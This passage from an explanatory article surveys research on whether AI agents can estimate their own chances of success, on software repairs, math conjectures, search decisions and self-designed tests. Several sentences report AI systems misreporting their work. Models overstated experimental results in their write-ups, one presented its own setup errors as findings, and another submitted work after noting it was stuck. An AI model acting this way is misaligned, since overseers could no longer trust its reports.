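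A high threshold also doesn't necessarily reflect a dislike of risk. An agent that reported an 80% chance of success but acted as if it were 50% would make the same choices. The instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers told the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Whatever its source, caution made money here because it offset the inflated estimates. It would have reduced the earnings of a well-calibrated agent. If such an agent accepted only contracts above 80%, it would turn down those with a 70% chance of success, which earn an average of 40 cents each.

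### Confidence during longer repairs

The third experiment used 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported by users of open-source programs. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models estimated their chance of success after every tool call and again after submitting their work. Barkan and colleagues told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than successful repairs. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models read the code and tried things out.

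Most models' predictions did not improve as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after submitting their work than after their first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, and some did worse.

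The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on the tasks they would complete, so in the early steps they got better at ranking tasks by their chance of success. Their confidence then slowly rose on the tasks they would fail as well, until their ranking was worse than at the beginning. A supervisor using these estimates to decide when to step in would have learned more from them early in a task than near the end. Several Sonnet models' rankings improved again when the researchers asked them to assess the work they had submitted.

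### Before, during and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues got their estimates from separate copies of the model, which either read the code before a repair or looked at what the working agent had done so far. The table shows the average predicted chance of success for the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with the AUROC in brackets.

| When the model gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
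|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
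| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Agents were much more likely to be confident in a repair that failed than to doubt one that succeeded. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

All three models ranked the repairs slightly less accurately after the work than before it, even though seeing the finished repair gave them more information than the task and the code alone. The evidence for a real decline is weak. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own, and if there were no real difference, all three models would still favour the earlier estimate one time in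 eight by chance. The results make it unlikely that seeing the finished repair helped a great deal, which is more surprising than a small decline would be.

One task suggests why seeing the solution might not help a model predict success. The agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was getting the exact name of a setting wrong. After seeing the finished code, it raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers anchor on a plausible-looking solution and stop thinking about what makes the task hard.

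The agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, dropping in 71% of the GPT-5.2-Codex runs and 97% of the Claude runs. Claude's average ended up below its actual success rate. These drops brought the estimates closer to actual success rates on average but did little to identify the runs that were going wrong. Average confidence in successful runs stayed within five percentage points of average confidence in failed runs throughout. Claude's confidence fell more in the runs that succeeded (by 46 points) than in those that failed (by 38), so stopping the runs with the largest drops would have been counterproductive. Gemini was a partial exception, since its ranking of runs improved from chance level to 0.64 by the halfway point.

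The Sonnet models in the earlier experiment had instead become more confident as they worked. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but they also collected the estimates differently. In the earlier one, the agent doing the repair gave the estimates and could take its planned next steps into account. A separate copy that looks at a half-finished repair may give a lower estimate simply because the repair is unfinished.

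Agents are also overconfident partway through long web research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026), whose tests included the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, found that agents were on average 77% confident at the halfway point but succeeded only 31% of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.46, which equals the gap between average confidence and success rate, so the agents were overconfident at practically every level of stated confidence. Their final estimates were better calibrated but still much too high.

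### When does looking for bugs help?

Kaddour and colleagues found that looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence of all three models but roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. The models may have found real problems and lowered their estimates for the repairs that had them. Or they may have lowered their estimates for all repairs, which also improves calibration when the original estimates are much too high.

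To tell these effects apart, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell for successful and failed repairs.

| Model | Average fall for successful repairs | Average fall for failed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

Looking for bugs added no detectable information to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of whether a repair would succeed, and left a calibration error of 0.30. When Kaddour and colleagues instead corrected the model's original estimates with a fitted curve, the error fell to 0.01. However, giving every repair a 35% chance of success would have brought the error to zero.

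For the other two models, estimates fell further for the repairs that had failed than for those that had worked, so looking for bugs probably did uncover something, although neither difference is statistically significant. Looking for bugs adds information if it leads the model to check something it would otherwise have taken for granted. In one failed repair to Open Library, an online book catalogue, the agent had added a new identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. An ordinary reviewer found this reasonable and gave the repair an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to find problems followed the data further, noticed that a later function would leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%.

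Even the improved estimates were worse than using each model's average success rate as the forecast for every task. That method would get Brier scores of about 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' own estimates, with the bug search, scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. A company that keeps records of how often its agent succeeds could therefore make better forecasts from those records than from the agent's own estimates, unless it used the records to correct the estimates.

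Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work, all three models agreed on whether a repair was more likely to pass or fail in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. After looking for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. A preference for their own work also doesn't explain the inflated estimates. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of passing and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave GPT's repairs 91% and its own only 72%.

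### Newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server or processing data. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models on such tasks, with two models small enough to run on a personal device. Each model estimated its chances of success from the task description alone. Each also attempted every task 32 times, which gave a much more precise measure of its ability than a single attempt would.

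| Model | Success rate, easier set | Overconfidence | Success rate, harder set | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The weaker models were more overconfident, but they weren't necessarily worse at assessing themselves. On the easier set, the three models' success rates span 31 percentage points, while their average predictions all lie between about 77% and 86%. If models of very different ability give similar estimates, the weakest will look the most overconfident. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on this kind of work. On the easier set, its overconfidence was 16 points lower than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its predictions were hardly different, and about 13 of those points came from its higher success rate.

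The accuracy of the predictions varied between tasks. On a task that involved logging in to a web service, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved spaces (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model had to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, and give a probability for each. It then worked on them until the beginning of September, with web search, computation and other copies of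 the model to check its arguments. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, either because someone had settled them before the forecast or because the model hadn't stated the problem properly.

For the remaining 87 conjectures, the model's average estimate of success was 62%, which implies that it would settle about 54. It settled nine, or 10%, which is still a remarkable mathematical result. Its forecasts were very poor, with a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by estimating 50% for every conjecture. Its estimates were more useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71.

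| Estimated chance | Conjectures | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

A mathematician with limited time could have used these estimates to decide where to start. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues found that the high estimates often reflected a mathematical structure that the model could exploit. But the model also tended to mistake a promising reduction of the problem for a complete proof. Its only 90% estimate was for a conjecture that it reduced to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove.

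The way the model chose the conjectures probably exaggerated its overconfidence. It selected ones it predicted it could solve, so the list was likely to include problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. A list drawn up by someone else might have shown less overconfidence. The quality of the model's ranking is also uncertain. With nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for the AUROC. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this interval treats the conjectures as independent and five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely linked problems.

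Newer agents can also overrate work they have just finished. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then scored their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8's programs passed an average of 65% of the hidden tests, and GPT-5.5's passed about 60%. Both models scored themselves around 20 points too high, and their scores were only weakly related to how well they had done on each program. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, but Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated its own.

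Self-reports can still be extremely accurate in the right conditions. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents translated advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, reported at the end of each task whether they had solved it. Their reports matched the independent grader's verdict in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and the other ten were all false claims of success. This is probably because agents can run Lean themselves before reporting and get nearly the same verdict as the grader. Agents that repair software usually have to judge their work without seeing the tests used to grade it.

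### Choosing to search

The contract experiment suggests that overconfident agents can still make useful decisions if something makes them cautious enough. In *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) found an example when they gave 500 difficult science questions to four Qwen3 models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters. For each question, the model could either answer or ask to search for knowledge it lacked. In a separate conversation, the same model answered the question several times without searching, and the researchers counted the question as failed only if all the answers were wrong. The models chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they failed than on questions they got right.

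Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that models mostly anticipate their own failures. It sounds much more encouraging than the results for software repairs, but the underlying ability may be about the same. A choice between two options is equivalent to an estimate with only two values, and its AUROC depends only on the gap between the two search rates:

AUROC = ½ + (search rate on failures − search rate on successes)/2

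A gap of 27 to 36 points corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64 to 0.68. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.62 and 0.64 before their repairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored 0.71 on its conjectures. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but all of these models had a moderate ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. The Qwen3 models' choices look better mainly because a choice between searching and answering doesn't reveal inflated probabilities.

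The instructions also helped the models decide when to search. Ye and colleagues told them to search whenever they were less than 90% confident, which compensates for overconfidence much as a high threshold did in the contracts. They also told the models to search by default if a question involved theorems, specialized techniques or formulas from a particular field. A model could follow that rule by looking at the type of question, without assessing its own ability. Because it could reason step by step before choosing, it may also have tried to solve the question first and searched when it got stuck.

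The models could sometimes identify what knowledge they lacked. When a model chose to search, it gave a diagnosis of what knowledge was missing, and a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, compared this with the actual cause of its failure. If every failure with a matching diagnosis had become a success, accuracy would have risen by an average of 14 percentage points. This estimate is generous because Qwen3.7-Max could accept a diagnosis broader than the real problem, and because finding the right information doesn't guarantee a right answer.

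### Asking for help

Agents did much worse when they had to notice that something was missing. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks in software repair and database queries and had people remove or obscure three to five essential details in each. One database task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, which supplied a missing detail only when asked about it specifically. The table shows how often four leading models of early 2026 succeeded in at least one of three attempts, and what share of the missing details they asked about.

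| Model | Task | Success with all details supplied | Success when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database queries | 86% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database queries | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database queries | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database queries | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software repair | 67% | 2% | 24% |
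| GPT-5.4 | Software repair | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software repair | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software repair | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The drop in success makes the agents look worse at asking than they were, because they had to find every missing detail to complete a task. An agent with a 60% chance of asking about each of four details would ask about all four only 13% of the time. But the last column shows that the agents were still bad at asking. In software repair, no model asked about even half of what it needed to know.

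Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures, and found that the GPT models usually proceeded on a wrong assumption without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. An agent can therefore recognize a problem without acting on it, and a test that examined only the agent's questions would not have detected this.

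These results are compatible with *Search2Skill*, where the Qwen3 models could choose to search or answer on every question and had rules about when to search. In HiL-Bench, the agents had to interrupt work that seemed to be going well, and most of the gaps became visible only as they explored. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details in database queries when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. The missing details also concerned what the user wanted, such as what counts as a quick pit stop, so an agent could understand its own programming ability perfectly and still fail to ask about them.

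Training can improve this kind of judgment. Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, for each question that addressed a missing detail and penalized it for irrelevant or repeated questions. On new tasks, the trained model asked better questions and succeeded more often. Versions trained only on database queries or only on software repair also improved at the other task, so they had learned something more general than which details tend to be missing from one kind of task.

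### Stopping, and trusting others

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognize tasks that are impossible because they lack a tool. The researchers created 1,036 such tasks by having GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 complete ordinary tasks, then removing the tools that all three had used. Human checkers confirmed that about 94% of a sample were impossible. Nine models then had to decide, before starting, whether to go ahead or stop. The best, GPT-5.5, wrongly went ahead on 23.5% of the tasks, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, on 73.9%. On simulated customer service tasks for shops and airlines, which involve many steps that depend on one another, DeepSeek V4 Flash went ahead 99% of the time.

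An agent can have a low rate of wrongly going ahead through caution alone, so the rate has to be read together with how often the agent completes possible tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 51% of the original tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 60%, but it went ahead on 55% of the impossible ones. Cheng and colleagues found that the average rate of wrongly going ahead fell from 54.6% to 17.5% when one agent made the plan and another carried it out.

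To know when to hand over a task, an agent must compare its own ability with someone else's, and agents can get this wrong even when they don't need help. One test in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* gave agents astronomy questions and access to a specialist model that was worse at answering them than their own models, but the agents rarely declined its help. They may have assumed that a specialist must know more, or they may never have tried answering the questions themselves to compare.

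## What happens when agents are free to test themselves?

An agent deciding whether it needs a specialist's help with astronomy could try a few astronomy questions and look up the answers. In December 2026, Variengien let frontier models test their own capabilities in this way, with web access and the ability to write and run code. The models barely revised their views of themselves. Most of the revisions came from working out when their training text ended, rather than from attempting difficult tasks.

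### Names, dates and index scores

Variengien also asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models to guess which AI model they were. The models had no system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally tell a chatbot its name, and could give several guesses with a weight for each. They correctly identified their family, Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier, such as Haiku or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

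Variengien asked models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists measured scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Recent models underestimated their scores, and even Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5.

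A model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text it was trained on, gives it some evidence about its abilities. If it can recall events from early 2026, its developer must have released it after that, and newer models are generally better. This reasoning is sound, but it only supports an estimate of how good AI in general was at the time. A small model and a large one with the same cutoff would reach the same estimate, even if one could do far more than the other.

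Hard tasks would give much stronger evidence than easy ones. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to being an older model or a newer one. It tries ten easy tasks, each of which the older model completes 95% of the time and the newer one 99% of the time. If it completes them all, the odds that it is the newer model rise only to (0.99/0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.5 to 1. If it instead tries three hard tasks, each of which the older model completes 20% of the time and the newer one 60% of the time, and completes them all, the odds rise to 3³, or 27 to 1.

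A model that chose easy tasks would be right to change its estimate of its own abilities very little. But a model with web access could find a difficult benchmark, look up earlier models' scores, attempt a sample of the questions and compare its results. This would take some time and computation, but far less than the testing behind an index score.

Variengien suspects that models form their views of themselves mainly from text about other models, such as the leading systems of a year or two earlier. Developers put models through millions of rounds of reinforcement learning on very hard tasks, yet the models seem to retain nothing from this about their own abilities. Reinforcement learning makes successful actions more likely, but it doesn't necessarily leave a record of how often the model succeeded, so the model may have nothing to recall.

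The results fit this explanation, but they don't rule out another. Most of the index scores in a model's training text belong to earlier models, so it may not know what a good score is for a model released later. It could then give too low a number even if it had a fairly accurate idea of which tasks it can do. Variengien presents the findings as "quick experimental results", and it would take a larger study to tell whether models misjudge their own abilities or just don't know the scale. That study could ask models to predict their success rates on benchmarks that they can read in full.

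### A low general estimate and a high estimate for the task

The finding that some models underrate themselves seems to contradict the finding that agents overestimate their chances on single tasks. The results may differ partly because the models tested were different, since most of the evidence of overconfidence comes from models released before autumn 2026. But the same model could also make both mistakes.

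A simple formula from the theory of educational testing shows how. If a is a model's ability and d is a task's difficulty on the same scale, the chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a − d))

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. It can underrate its ability and still be badly overconfident if it underrates the task's difficulty by more. Suppose its true ability is 2 and the task's true difficulty is 3, which gives it a 27% chance of success. If it estimates its ability at 1 and the difficulty at 0, it will predict a 73% chance.

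This fits some of the failures in software repair, where models judged a plan or finished code plausible and overlooked the detail that made it fail. A model asked about its general level has no particular task to misjudge, so it may fall back on what it has read about AI. But there is no direct evidence that models combine an estimate of their ability with an estimate of difficulty, and they may answer questions about their general level and about particular tasks in unrelated ways. Researchers could test this by telling a model that its index score is higher than it estimated and checking whether its predictions for individual tasks also rise. If they did, correcting a model's underestimate of its general level would worsen its overconfidence on tasks.

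Even an exact index score would give a model little information about where its limits lie. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, at 167. The gap between models can be much wider on practical work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but Fable met 17 percentage points more of Epoch's standard for its employees.

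### Knowing more than it claims to know

A model can also underrate itself on specific questions. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) reports this from work on backtesting, which means checking a trading method by applying it to past data. If the method relies on a language model that already remembers what happened, the test is worthless. Investors therefore need to know which past events the model knows about, and an obvious way to find out is to ask it.

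Nie built a benchmark called FinDendro from 2,226 dated facts about the United States between 1999 and 2026, including monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. For each fact, one question asks only for the value. Others have the model choose a value and claim either to know it or to be guessing. Some facts are easy to guess because a figure often stays the same from one month to the next or one outcome is much more common than the others. Nie controlled for this, which kept guessing accuracy at about 27%.

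GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of them. Among the facts it said it didn't know, it got 61% right. Most of the other leading models also understated their knowledge.

Some of those correct answers must have been luck. If GPT-5 knew a share k of the facts it disclaimed and guessed the rest with 27% accuracy, then

k + 0.27(1 − k) = 0.61

which gives k = 0.47. By this estimate, GPT-5 knew nearly half of what it said it didn't know. The true share may be lower, since a model that roughly remembers the state of the economy in 2018 can guess an unemployment figure better than chance without remembering the figure itself.

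The three percentages also suggest that GPT-5's claims to know a fact were very reliable. Facts that it disclaimed but got right make up 0.62 × 0.61, or 38%, of the total. Its other correct answers make up another 38%, the same share as the facts it claimed to know. If all three percentages describe the same set of facts, GPT-5 was right about practically everything it claimed to know, and it claimed half of everything it got right. Treating its claims as yes-or-no predictions gives an AUROC of about 0.75, slightly better than the agents in the previous section achieved on repairs, conjectures and science questions. GPT-5's claims were informative but too cautious, unlike most agents' estimates for repairs, which were somewhat informative but far too high.

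Models also changed what they claimed to know when their knowledge hadn't changed. In another version of the question, Nie told them to answer as though it were a specific past date. They then stopped claiming to know the outcome in most cases, but their answers were just as accurate as before.

Some models instead overestimated their knowledge, claiming to know facts from up to seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended. A model that used such claims to estimate its cutoff could therefore place it almost two years too late, and the error would carry over into any estimate of its abilities based on that date.

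Nie concludes that investors should find out what a model knows by testing it with questions, rather than relying on its own account or the cutoff date its developer gives. An agent with web access could test itself the same way. It could write down its answers to a few hundred dated questions, look up the official figures and find the date after which its accuracy falls to the level of guessing. This should work well because someone else has already published the right answers. Most of what agents do has no such answer key, so an agent testing itself has to write the tasks and mark them.

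### A model that writes its own tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built a system in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". Both can be the same model. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both roles. The subject reasoned step by step but had no tools, so the system tested a language model and not an agent. It runs in a loop:

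1. The program keeps an archive of the tasks found so far. It begins with trivial ones, such as repeating the words "Hello, world!", and in every round it shows the scientist a random sample.
2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks that test one ability. It writes the instructions, several examples and the scoring rule as a Python program. It then looks for mistakes, checks how easily the subject can do the tasks and makes them harder or easier.
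3. A novelty filter finds the most similar tasks in the archive by comparing numerical representations of their descriptions. The scientist discards the proposal unless it is "interestingly new" by comparison.
4. The subject attempts each task several times.
5. If a task has a single correct answer, the Python program checks it. Otherwise GPT-4o judges the answer. The system records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a failure if it fails consistently, and the task joins the archive.

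After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and the interpretation of legal texts. Each cost about ten cents to create. Some revealed failures that a person might not have thought to look for. For example, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalize each word and replace "dog" with "cat", but it did only the first two steps. It did solve a new logic puzzle with 17 clues.

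Lu and colleagues then asked people recruited online to check the tasks and the marking. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly matched the automatic ones, with an F1 score of 0.86. In most disagreements, the automatic marking had passed an answer that people considered wrong. Agreement was lowest on the tasks that people rated "Very Difficult".

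An F1 score of 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were right. If people accepted 75% of the answers, a judge that passed everything would also score 0.86, because it would find all the right answers and be correct 75% of the time. The automatic marking did fail some answers, but the score alone doesn't show how well it caught mistakes. The low agreement on very difficult tasks could mean that GPT-4o marked them badly, or that the participants did, since they were judging answers to questions they found very hard.

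One of the published successes shows that a flawed task can go undetected. The scientist asked for a three-dimensional object that matches three views. From the front, it has "a square base with a triangular top". The base is four units on each side and the top is three units high. From the side, the object is five units tall including the triangle. Taken literally, the front view makes the object seven units tall, which contradicts the side view. If "square" refers only to the shape of the base from above, the object is a block two units high with a pyramid on top. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid three units high, with a total height of five units, and left out the block. Lu and colleagues present this answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

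### Why self-made tests can miss the boundary

The system records which tasks the subject consistently completes and which it consistently fails. Tasks with mixed results, which make up the capability boundary, get neither label. The archive therefore shows tasks on either side of the boundary but not where the boundary lies. The scientist adjusts the difficulty of its tasks, which should bring some of them closer to the boundary. But the novelty filter selects tasks that differ from earlier ones, and locating the boundary precisely requires many similar tasks that vary only in difficulty.

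Searching for new tasks also has no natural end. After 5,000 rounds, about one in five of GPT-4o's proposals was still new enough to keep. Repeated runs produced similar collections, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the method gives a stable "capability signature" for each model. The collections may also be similar because the same model is likely to propose the same kinds of task each time. If GPT-4o never proposes a certain kind of task, repeating the experiment won't reveal whether it can do it.

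Marking causes a more serious problem. Suppose the true chance of success on a task is p, and the judge wrongly passes a share f of the bad answers and wrongly fails a share m of the good ones. The pass rate will be

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers. If it also passes 30% of bad answers, a task that the model completes 31% of the time will appear to have a 50% success rate, and the model's limit will be overestimated. If it passes 60% of bad answers, even an impossible task will have a 60% pass rate, and the model will never find a task it appears to fail more than half the time. The judge is probably more lenient on harder tasks, since a model that can't solve a problem often can't see why a solution is wrong. The marking would then be least reliable on the tasks that matter most for finding the limit.

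A model can also make the same error when writing a task and when attempting it. If it has a false belief about tax law, it may put that belief into both the answer key and its answer, and conclude that it knows tax law well. Repeating the test won't reveal the mistake, because the model makes it every time. Tasks whose answers a computer can check largely avoid this problem, as do tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify. For example, a model can multiply two large primes and later try to recover them from the product, which is a hard problem with a known answer. Automatic checking is one reason agents that could run a proof checker reported their own success so accurately.

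Even with perfect marking, Automated Capability Discovery would show only part of what self-testing requires. Its results go into an archive and a report for people to read. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether seeing these results would help GPT-4o predict its own performance. It might not, since the models in Variengien's experiments had ample opportunity to learn about themselves but changed their estimates very little.

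### Can models design tests that experts would use?

People find a test "clear and valid" if it makes sense and measures what it is supposed to measure, but experts who rely on tests to judge the risks of AI need more than that. METR held models to this higher standard in the work behind *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

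The verdict differs from the 92.2% in the online survey mostly because the standard was higher. A task about reversing the words of a sentence is valid, but METR already knows how current models do on such tasks. To be useful to METR, an evaluation has to test something important that existing ones miss, resist shortcuts and give results that its staff can interpret. An agent that only needs to decide whether to attempt a particular job could use a much cruder test. The verdict is therefore stronger evidence about whether models can replace the people who design evaluations than about whether models can find their own limits.

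Newsroom America also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This bears more directly on self-testing, because a model needs the same kind of judgment to mark its own open-ended work. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but developers find it harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

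Epoch AI gave agents a similar job in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models and set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

Careful elicitation is meant to prevent this mistake, which could easily happen when an agent tests itself. Suppose an agent can complete 80% of a set of tasks but cuts off 22% of its attempts too early, regardless of the task. It will measure its success rate as 0.80 × 0.78, or about 62%. Lenient marking makes an agent look better than it is, while a setup mistake like this one makes it look worse. The two errors could even cancel out, so that a flawed test gives an accurate score. To avoid setup mistakes like this, an agent has to look at why each attempt failed, not only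 at how many did.

Agents can exaggerate the results of experiments, too. InnovationEval tests whether AI can automate AI research, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the short answer as "not yet". Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. They had run the experiments themselves and had the measurements, so a lack of evidence can't explain the exaggeration.

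In Epoch's tests of staff work the following month, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people and relied on their first attempts. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. An agent with this preference would tend to pass its own work when testing itself, and would have little reason to try again. The small comparison of software repairs in the previous section found no consistent preference of this kind, since Gemini rated another model's repairs above its own. These results don't necessarily conflict, because whether a repair passes its tests is a question of fact, while the quality of a research plan or a chart depends on taste. A model may judge such work by the same taste that produced it.

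Epoch's staff did find part of the boundary of a model's capabilities during this work, by using the model. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their tests after finding that Fable 5.1's first chart was usually good enough to use, and Epoch's staff now leave some chart-making to AI. Finding this out required a clear standard, repeated attempts and people who could tell a good chart from a bad one.

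### Searching for tasks of middling difficulty

Under the formula that relates ability to difficulty, a tester learns the most from tasks that an agent completes about half the time. If an agent attempts n different tasks and has a chance p of completing each one, the standard error of its estimated ability is approximately

1/√(n · p(1 − p))

The table's middle column shows how many tasks it takes to reduce this error to half a unit. An error of that size would make a 50% chance of success look like 38% or 62%. The last column shows how often eight attempts at the same task would include both successes and failures.

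| Chance of success | Tasks needed | Eight attempts give mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 99% |
| 80% | 25 | 83% |
| 95% | 84 | 34% |
| 99% | 404 | 8% |

An agent can find its limit in one kind of work without thousands of varied tasks. It could begin with a task of moderate difficulty, try a harder one after each success and an easier one after each failure, and soon be working near its limit. Some computerized exams for people use much the same procedure. It works only if the agent can rank the tasks by difficulty and trust the marking.

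Training provides another reason to look for such tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model could invent challenges for itself and learn from them. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely, so it learns nothing from a task on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A system that lets a model write its own training tasks could reward it with

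1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is 1 for a task completed half the time and 0 for one with uniform results. The model that writes the tasks would need no insight into its own abilities. It could produce a great many, see how the attempts turn out and gradually write more of the kind that earned a reward.

Such a search can find the boundary of a model's abilities, but it can also pick up badly made tasks. A model may give one answer to an ambiguous question half the time and a different answer the other half, and a judge that marks at random will make any task look moderately difficult. The boundary also moves as the model learns, so the system has to keep measuring it.

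Moreover, the training system keeps the measurements, so the developer may finish training with a detailed record of which tasks the model completed half the time. If Variengien is right about reinforcement learning, the model has no memory of those results. Developers already tell chatbots their names in the system prompt because chatbots can't work them out alone. They could supply a summary of the model's successes and failures in the same way.

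## Do models know themselves, or only judge how hard a task looks?

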